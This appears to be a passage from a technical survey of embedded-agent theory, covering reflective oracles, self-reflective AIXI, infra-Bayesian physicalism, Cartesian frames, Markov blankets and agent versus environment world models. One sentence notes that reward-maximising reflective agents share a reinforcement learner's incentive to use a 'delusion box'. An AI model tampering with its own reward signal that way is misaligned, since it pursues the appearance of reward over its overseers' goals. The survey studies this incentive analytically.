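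Meulemans and colleagues construct a second oracle, the reflective universal inductor. It answers questions about the predictions of a mixture of machines that consult the inductor itself. An ordinary reflective oracle may assign arbitrary outputs to machines that run forever without producing one, but the inductor leaves them out. However, every agent that uses the inductor must have the same prior, and agents can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

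### Trusting one's own later choices

An agent that predicts its own actions can use those predictions to plan. The simplest such agent compares its options for the current step and assumes that afterward it will act as its self-model predicts. Wyeth proposes an agent of this kind, self-reflective AIXI, whose beliefs about actions and percepts come from a reflective oracle. Self-reflective AIXI has the advantage of not assuming that it will control all its later actions.

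Wyeth illustrates this with a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. Ordinary AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. Self-reflective AIXI can learn from its record that it tends to act badly there and stay out, without needing the special rule for corrupted actions that Wyeth worked out with Hutter. However, if a fault always swaps two commands, an agent with that rule can learn to send the opposite command, while self-reflective AIXI still selects the action it wants to happen. Wyeth considers this reasonable, since a decision theory should identify the best action for an agent that has control.

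The same caution can stop the agent from doing something safe. In another of Wyeth's examples, an agent wants to get from one island to another and is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. If arriving is worth 1, staying put 0.6 and drowning 0, an agent that takes a maximum over its later actions values jumping in at 1, because it assumes that it will choose to swim. Self-reflective AIXI jumps only if it is more than 60% sure that it will swim. If it starts out 50% sure, it never jumps, so it never learns that it would have swum. Wyeth suspects that this trade-off between avoiding harm and missing safe opportunities is unavoidable.

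Wyeth tried to prove that an agent that is nearly certain it will keep following this rule also acts nearly optimally, at least in deterministic environments. The proof currently fails because the agent may underestimate the value of actions it would not take. Wyeth doubts that the theorem is true as stated, though a different kind of oracle might repair it. Meulemans and colleagues have a related result for agents that look several steps ahead before relying on their self-model. If the number of steps grows without limit, these agents come to plan nearly as well as agents with an unlimited horizon. With a fixed number of steps, the proof needs an extra condition, which they show the universal prior violates.

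Wyeth also found that with reflective oracles, whether an agent's initial beliefs about itself and its environment are joint or separate matters less than expected. An agent with separate beliefs assigns every history the same probability as one with joint beliefs, up to a constant factor. A dualistic agent can therefore approximately learn that it is embedded, and an embedded agent can learn that it is not. The constant may still be large enough to affect early choices, such as how long two copies of an agent defect before they cooperate.

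### Utility over computations

All these reflective agents maximise rewards they receive in their percepts, so they would have the same incentive to use the delusion box as an ordinary reinforcement learner. The agent in Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism (2021) has a different kind of goal. Its hypotheses jointly describe the physical world and the outputs of programs. One hypothesis might be that a lamp is on exactly when a certain program outputs 1. The agent can be uncertain about the lamp, the program's output, or how they are related. Like other infra-Bayesian agents, it uses sets of probability distributions and judges a policy by the worst case in the set.

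The theory's central step is to work out which computations the world is running. Let $y$ be the actual outputs of all programs, and let $\alpha$ be the set of alternative outputs that would have left the physical world as it is. If the lamp follows the program and is on, an output of 0 would have required the lamp to be off, so $\alpha$ contains only 1 and the program counts as running. If the lamp would be on whatever the program's output, $\alpha$ can contain both 0 and 1, and there is no evidence that the program is running. Utility is a function of $y$ and $\alpha$, so it depends on what programs output and on which of those outputs the physical world reflects.

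The agent's own program is one of these computations. The agent considers what would follow if that program produced one output or another everywhere it runs in the world, so the theory doesn't need to give the agent a special location or fixed input and output channels. An agent that values certain computations can also avoid an ontological crisis. It can switch from a classical to a quantum model of physics and keep its utility function, as long as it can tell which computations run under each model.

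The drawback of Kosoy's approach is that it requires monotonicity, which means that, for given outputs, running more computations never lowers utility. The central step can show that at least certain computations are running, but it never rules out that more are. Without monotonicity, an agent that assumes the worst would believe that every computation it dislikes is running, whatever it did.

This requirement is hard to reconcile with common values. Suppose one computation amounts to a happy life and another to a life of constant pain. The agent can assign a utility of 2 to the happy life, 1 to the painful one and 0 to no life, and so work to make lives happier. But it cannot rank no life above a painful one. Many people would want to prevent a life of constant pain, and no utility function that the theory permits can represent that preference directly. The objection is serious because the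 requirement follows from how the theory identifies computations, so a modeller cannot drop it without changing either that step or the worst-case rule. The theory also gives no practical way to compute what its agent would do.

### A world that is always bigger

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) models an agent that is always smaller than its world. The environment is a universal computer whose rules are the same everywhere and act only between neighbouring parts, as in the Game of Life. The agent is a finite region of this computer that works as an automaton, a machine with a fixed set of internal states. It reads inputs at its edge, updates its internal state and writes outputs. The rest of the environment can grow without limit, so it can't be matched by making the agent larger.

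Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if the agent's inputs include everything nearby that can affect it over some number of steps, its surroundings form a POMDP with infinitely many states. The agent is equivalent to a policy with limited memory acting in it. The standard model therefore describes one region of a larger computation. An agent with ten binary cells of internal state can be in at most 1,024 states, so with constant input it must start repeating within 1,024 steps. For any finite agent, there are sequences of inputs and outputs that it cannot produce.

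The paper also proposes a goal suited to such an agent, which it calls interactivity. Let $K(x)$ be the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$, and let $K(x \mid y)$ be the length of the shortest program that does so when given $y$. The interactivity of an agent is

$$K(\text{future}) - K(\text{future} \mid \text{past}),$$

where both terms refer to the agent's inputs and outputs. An agent that always heats scores close to 0, because its future is simple with or without the past. An agent that tosses a coin also scores close to 0, because its past is no help in predicting its future. A high score requires complicated behaviour that follows from experience. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent's capacity limits its maximum score, and that more capacity allows a higher one.

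They offer interactivity as a measure of how well an agent can keep adapting, and describe this claim as speculative. The exact measure can be high even for a machine that doesn't adapt. For example, a machine that repeats a random block of 1,000 bits needs a large memory to do so, but it never adapts to anything. It still scores about 1,000 over the next block, because describing that block takes about 1,000 bits without the past and far fewer with it.

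No agent can calculate the exact measure in general, so Lewandowski and colleagues replace it with one based on prediction errors. The agent simulates its own future twice, once with its predictor frozen and once with the predictor still learning, and its score is the reduction in error due to learning. The repeating machine scores 0 once it has learned the pattern. They prove that an agent with this goal does worse if it stops learning, though this follows almost directly from the definition, since a frozen predictor can't reduce its error by learning. The result doesn't show that an agent with an ordinary goal must keep adapting, and a fixed switch may be enough in the heated room.

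In the experiment by Lewandowski and colleagues, agents observed only their own actions and tried to keep them learnable but never fully learned. Deep networks with the usual nonlinear units failed to keep this up, and their actions had no predictable structure. Deep linear networks succeeded, with actions that resembled a slowly changing wave. Adding layers raised their score a lot, while widening them raised it slightly. These results are evidence about learning algorithms more than about embeddedness, because the agents did not run inside a universal environment.

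### What each model gives up

| Model | Can a program compute the agent? | How it handles self-reference | What its goal can depend on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space-time embedding | Yes, but no program can find the best one in general | Leaves it to the chosen program | Any part of the world's history |
| Reflective-oracle agents | Only in the limit | Randomises where a definite answer would be wrong | Rewards in the agent's percepts |
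| Infra-Bayesian physicalism | No practical method is known | Treats its own program as one computation among many | Which computations run and what they output, but never a preference for fewer |
| Computationally embedded agent | Yes | Learns approximate predictions of its own behaviour | How complicated and how learnable its own behaviour is |

Models in which the agent fits inside its world offer little guidance on how it should reason. Orseau and Ring leave the reasoning to whatever program the designer selects, and Lewandowski and colleagues give their agent a learning algorithm but no guarantee that its beliefs will be good. Reflective oracles provide such guarantees, but only for agents with unlimited computing power. Such an agent has no use for a calculator or notes, so the theory can't explain why a real agent would use them. Wyeth once hoped to extend the theory of AIXI to limited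 agents but has given up on doing so directly.

The difficulty may come partly from how much a complete theory would have to specify. Wyeth argues that a rigorous theory of embedded agents with limited computing power would have to specify something like the best program for a given physical machine, or for machines of every size. Even an approximate answer would amount to practical instructions for building a highly capable AI system.

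## Where does the agent end and its environment begin?

In Lewandowski and colleagues' model, the agent is a region of a larger computation that follows the same rules everywhere, so nothing in the rules marks where the agent stops. The laws of physics likewise describe how matter moves but do not distinguish agents from other matter. Yet a modeller must draw a boundary before specifying states, observations and actions, because an observation is whatever crosses the boundary inwards and an action is whatever crosses it outwards.

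So far, the agent in the heated room has been only the control rule, and the sensor has been part of the environment. Suppose the rule is the simple switch, which heats after "cold" and waits after "warm", and a modeller counts the sensor as part of the agent. The agent's input is then the actual temperature, so the room becomes a fully observed MDP. The sensor's errors become randomness in the agent's policy, which heats a cold room with probability 0.8 and a warm one with probability 0.2. Every event in the room is as likely as before, and the agent's average reward over the next step is still 0.53.

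However, the agent is no longer optimal when the sensor is inside it. No policy could earn more than 0.53 with the sensor outside, but with the sensor inside, the best policy always heats a cold room and never heats a warm one. That policy earns $(0.5 + 0.7)/2 = 0.6$, so the agent has a regret of 0.07. The modeller could remove this regret by considering only policies that a device with a faulty sensor could carry out, but that is a further choice about how to describe the device.

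The boundary also differs from agent to agent. If two controllers shared the room, each would be part of the other's environment, along with the weather. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about causal models, in which the division between the model's variables and the outside influences on them is specific to each agent.

### Cartesian frames

In *Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant (2020) developed a mathematical way to compare different boundaries. Let $W$ be a set of possible worlds. A Cartesian frame over $W$ is a triple $C = (A, E, \cdot)$, where $A$ is the set of the agent's options, $E$ is the set of ways the environment could be, and the function $\cdot$ takes an option $a$ and an environment $e$ to a world $a \cdot e$. A frame with finitely many options and environments can be written as a matrix whose entries are worlds. In Garrabrant's example,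 a person who doesn't know the weather decides whether to carry an umbrella.

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| **Umbrella** | $ur$ | $us$ |
| **No umbrella** | $nr$ | $ns$ |

A property of the world is a set $S$ of worlds. The agent can ensure $S$ if at least one row lies entirely inside $S$:

$$S \in \mathrm{Ensure}(C) \iff \text{there is an } a \in A \text{ such that } a \cdot e \in S \text{ for all } e \in E.$$

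The agent can prevent $S$ if at least one row lies entirely outside $S$, and it controls $S$ if it can both ensure and prevent it. The person controls whether they have an umbrella, $\{ur, us\}$, because the first row is inside this set and the second is outside it. They can ensure that they stay dry, $\{ur, us, ns\}$, by taking the umbrella. But they can't prevent it, because even without an umbrella they stay dry if the sun shines. They can neither ensure nor prevent rain.

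Garrabrant derives observations, which aren't part of the definition of a frame, from the agent's options. An agent can observe $S$ if, for any two of its options, it also has the option of following the first when $S$ is true and the second when $S$ is false. The person in the matrix can't observe rain, because there is no row for "umbrella only if it rains". If they could look outside first, the matrix would gain that row, $(ur, ns)$, and its opposite, $(nr, us)$. They could then observe rain, and they would also control whether their umbrella matches the weather.

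If $E$ is not empty, no agent can both observe and control the same property. Suppose one option ensures $S$ and another prevents it. If the agent could also observe $S$, it would have an option that prevents $S$ when $S$ is true and ensures $S$ when $S$ is false, which is contradictory. Emmy has the same problem with her road map, since the builders' route depends on what she draws.

The same four worlds fit several frames.

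| Agent | Size of matrix | What it controls | What it observes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person who can't see the weather | 2 × 2 | Whether there is an umbrella | Nothing |
| A person who can see the weather | 4 × 2 | The umbrella, and whether it matches the weather | Whether it rains |
| The weather | 2 × 2 | Whether it rains | Nothing |
| A powerless bystander | 1 × 4 | Nothing | Everything |
| The person and the weather together | 4 × 1 | Everything | Nothing |

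The weather's frame is the first matrix with its rows and columns swapped.

This sense of "observe" is far from the ordinary one. An agent with a single option, like the bystander, meets the condition trivially, even if it is blind. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* gives another odd case, in which a meteor might strike before the person is born. In this case the person controls nothing, since no option guarantees an umbrella, but counts as able to observe the meteor.

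The theory can also compare agents in different frames. A morphism from $(A, E, \cdot)$ to $(B, F, \star)$ is a pair of functions, $g$ from $A$ to $B$ and $h$ from $F$ to $E$, such that

$$a \cdot h(f) = g(a) \star f \quad \text{for all } a \in A \text{ and } f \in F.$$

If there is a morphism from one agent to another, the second is at least as strong as the first. A morphism exists from the person who can't see the weather to the person who can, and it matches each option and each kind of weather with itself. None exists in the other direction, because the person who can't see the weather has no row that could stand in for "umbrella only if it rains".

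In *Cartesian Frames*, a version for philosophers, Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021) use such comparisons to define subagents. A sales department is a subagent of its corporation, and a person who has made a commitment, and so has fewer options, is a subagent of the person they were before. Frames can also describe the world in less detail. If all that matters is whether the person gets wet, the entries of the umbrella matrix become "dry" and "dry" in the first row, and "wet" and "dry" in the second.

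A frame describes what an agent could do, without probabilities or utilities, so it can't predict what the agent will do. It also requires an entry for every option, including those the agent will not take. For an agent inside a deterministic world, filling in those entries means deciding what would happen if it acted differently, and decision theorists disagree about how to do that. The theory therefore lets modellers reason precisely about boundaries, but they still have to supply the boundaries themselves.

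### Is agency relative to a frame?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that whether a system is an agent at all depends on choices the observer makes. They start from an account by Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, which they divide into four properties. They then argue that an observer can't test for any of the four without making a further choice, and they call the four choices together a reference frame. (This is more than a Cartesian frame, which supplies only a boundary and a set of options.)

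| Property | What the observer must choose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Individuality: the system is distinct from its surroundings | A boundary | A person feeling their way with a stick may or may not include the stick |
| Source of action: the system originates what it does | The variables in a causal model | A bird flaps its wings, but a wrecking ball knocks over a wall |
| Normativity: the system has a goal | A rule for which goals are meaningful | A rock could have the goal of rolling downhill |
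| Adaptivity: the system changes its behaviour in response to its inputs | Which changes count | A fixed policy reacts to each state, but the policy itself never changes |

The argument for the second property is based on Kenton and colleagues' finding that their test for agents depends on the choice of causal variables. The argument for the third is based on results like Shah's construction, which show that every behaviour fits some goal.

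Some of these arguments are stronger than others. The disagreement about adaptivity is mostly about what the word means, because two observers can disagree about whether a fixed policy is adaptive and still agree about everything the system will do. The boundary is also a special case, since moving it changes which system the observers are discussing. Abel and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that the other three properties would still depend on a frame. Normativity matters most, because a system with no meaningful goal would not be an agent on any of the usual accounts.

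Agency can be relative to a frame without the choice of frame being arbitrary, as Abel and colleagues call it, because some frames allow far better predictions than others. Suppose an observer checks a working thermostat 100 times and finds the room too cold half the time. Using a frame in which the thermostat receives the room's temperature and aims to keep it near the setting, the observer can predict all 100 outputs, which saves 100 bits compared with guessing. If the observer draws the boundary so that the thermometer's signal is in neither the agent nor its inputs, the same goal doesn't help predict the outputs. Mentioning a goal also doesn't improve predictions for a broken thermostat whose output never changes, or for the twitching robot.

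Abel and colleagues similarly suggest that Dennett's intentional stance could become a principle for choosing frames by their predictive or explanatory power, but they leave this for later work. Such a principle would rule out many strange frames but would not always leave just one. The two descriptions of the heated room, with the sensor inside or outside the agent, give every event the same probability, so we could not choose between them by their predictions. An engineer who has to replace the sensor will probably want it outside the agent, while a customer comparing finished thermostats will probably want it inside.

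### Looking for the boundary in the statistics

Some researchers hope to find the boundary in a system's statistics, using the Markov blanket, which Judea Pearl introduced in 1988. A variable's blanket is a set of other variables such that anyone who knows their values can learn nothing more about the variable from the rest of the system.

Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, illustrate the Markov blanket with a burglar alarm. A burglar or a cat can cause movement, which can set off the alarm. A power surge can also set it off, and a neighbour calls if she hears it. The blanket of "movement" consists of its causes (the burglar and the cat), its effect (the alarm) and the other cause of that effect (the surge). The surge is included because, once the alarm has gone off, learning that there was a surge makes movement less likely. The neighbour's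 call is outside the blanket because it adds no information about movement once we know whether the alarm went off.

The neuroscientist Karl Friston gave blankets a much larger role in the free energy principle, the theory behind active inference. Friston divides a system into external states $\psi$, internal states $\lambda$, and a blanket made up of sensory states $s$ and active states $a$. Given the blanket, the inside and the outside are independent:

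$$p(\psi, \lambda \mid s, a) = p(\psi \mid s, a)\, p(\lambda \mid s, a).$$

*The Markov blankets of life* (Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues, 2018) holds that a Markov blanket defines the boundary of a living system "in a statistical sense", and that small blankets can assemble into larger ones. *Multiscale integration* makes the stronger claim that the blanket is what sets a thing apart from everything else, and identifies a cell's blanket with its membrane.

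The best-known demonstration is Friston's 2013 simulation of a "primordial soup" of particles that affect each other at short range. Friston recorded the electrochemical influences between particles, took the eight most densely connected particles as the internal states, and traced their blanket, which surrounded them like a membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues find this unsurprising because the forces were short-range and the particles densely packed. They also point out that the result depends on the modeller's choices. Friston fixed the number of internal states in advance and ignored the Newtonian forces between particles, and a different threshold for counting two particles as connected would have given a very different network.

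*A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2020) found that writers on the principle had used two different definitions of a blanket. One is the independence condition above. The other requires that the inside and the outside affect each other only through the sensory and active states, never directly. The paper proved with counterexamples that neither definition implies the other.

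The heated room satisfies the condition on influence, because the room affects the controller only through readings and the controller affects the room only through commands. But it does not satisfy the independence condition. Suppose that the controller has been running for a long time, the sensor reads "cold" and the controller heats. The room is warm with probability 0.69 if the controller also heated at the step before, but at most 0.35 if it waited. The controller's stored belief reflects which of these happened, so someone who knows the current reading and command could still learn about the temperature by inspecting the controller's memory. Conditioning on the whole history of readings and commands would restore independence, but that history is not a physical surface.

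Biehl and colleagues also gave a counterexample to the original version of the principle's central lemma, which was supposed to show that a system with a blanket appears to infer the state of its surroundings by Bayes's rule. They conclude that this interpretation isn't sufficiently justified. Their criticism doesn't affect models that assume an agent minimises free energy, and they leave open whether the general idea can be repaired. Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) replied in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* that some of these observations were correct but none undermined the principle.

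Bruineberg and colleagues' main objection is philosophical. Pearl's blankets are features of a model, just as contour lines are features of a map and not of the hillside. Friston and others treat blankets as real boundaries, which requires assumptions beyond the mathematics.

One of their examples is the knee-jerk reflex. Neurons in a patient's spine can fire because the brain sends a command or because a doctor taps the knee with a hammer. The hammer is another cause of the command's effect, so this method puts it in the command's blanket and makes it part of the patient's boundary. A more detailed model would add the tendon and the nerve between the hammer and the spine, and the blanket would then include the nerve's signal instead of the hammer. But a modeller can keep adding closer causes, down to the chemicals at a single synapse, and the boundary moves each time. This dependence on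 the model's level of detail is a stronger objection than the odd result about the hammer, because it applies even when the boundary looks sensible in a particular model.

Defenders of the principle accept part of this. *From cognitivism to autopoiesis* describes a blanket's boundaries as "essentially relative and variable", with blankets nested inside blankets almost without end. *On Bayesian mechanics* answers doubts about how common blankets are by arguing that essentially all physical systems have them, because in a very general class of systems the probability of finding one approaches 1 as the system grows. If that is right, having a blanket can't distinguish an agent from a rock. However, how common blankets are depends heavily on how they are defined. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025), which develops algorithms that use data to divide complex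 systems into objects, notes that one kind of blanket rarely occurs even in systems that have a blanket structure.

### A world model of what?

Even after fixing the boundary, a modeller can model more than one process. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of model. An environment model predicts observations for any sequence of actions, an agent model predicts actions for any sequence of observations, and a joint model predicts what the agent and environment will actually do together. In each case, the smallest perfect model treats two histories as the same state if they lead to the same predictions.

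In their example, the environment contains a hidden bit, 0 or 1. The action "reset" replaces the bit with the result of a fair coin toss, and "hold" leaves it unchanged. After each action, the agent gets a reading of the bit that is wrong, say, 20% of the time. The agent is a controller with three memory states. It resets and then holds once. If the reading after that hold is 1, it holds once more before resetting, and if the reading is 0, it resets immediately.

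| Model | States needed |
|---|---|
| Environment, for any actions | Infinitely many |
| Agent, for any observations | 3 |
| Agent and environment together | 5 |
| Environment, only for actions that this controller would take | 6 |

The environment model needs infinitely many states because somebody could hold the bit forever. Each reading of 1 then quadruples the odds that the bit is 1. If every reading is 1, the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.8, 0.94, 0.985 and so on without repeating, and each value gives a different prediction for the next reading.

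The joint model needs only five states because this controller never holds more than twice in a row. When the controller is about to reset, the current bit doesn't matter, so one state is enough. When it is about to hold for the first time, the probability that the bit is 1 is either 0.8 or 0.2, depending on the reading after the reset. When it is about to hold again, it has just read a 1, so the probability is either 0.94 or 0.5. The restricted environment model in the last row has the same five states, plus one for questions about actions that the controller would not take. Baltieri and colleagues prove that such a restricted model needs at most one more state than the joint model.

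A claim that an agent "has a world model" must therefore specify which process the model covers and for which actions. A program that learned only from recordings of this controller could use five states to predict every future recording as well as possible. It would have no basis for predicting the tenth reading if somebody held the bit ten times in a row, and its predictions could fail if the controller changed its habits. An agent's ability to predict its usual experience is thus weak evidence that it knows what its other actions would do. The agents in Richens and colleagues' theorem need an environment model because their goals can require long and unusual sequences of actions. An agent with one fixed task may need only the restricted model, or none at all.

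The distinction also matters to researchers who look for world models inside neural networks. An internal state that is enough to predict observations might not be enough to predict the network's own actions. Baltieri and colleagues therefore recommend asking which of the three processes a representation describes before asking whether it is a belief.

The environment is simple, even though its model needs infinitely many states. Two hidden states and one error rate describe it completely. A predictor only has to count how many more 1s than 0s it has seen since the last reset, but this count has no upper limit, so no device with a fixed amount of memory can always store it. The number of states also depends on where the modeller draws the boundary between agent and environment. If the faulty sensor belongs to the agent, the agent receives the bit itself, and the environment model needs only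 two states.
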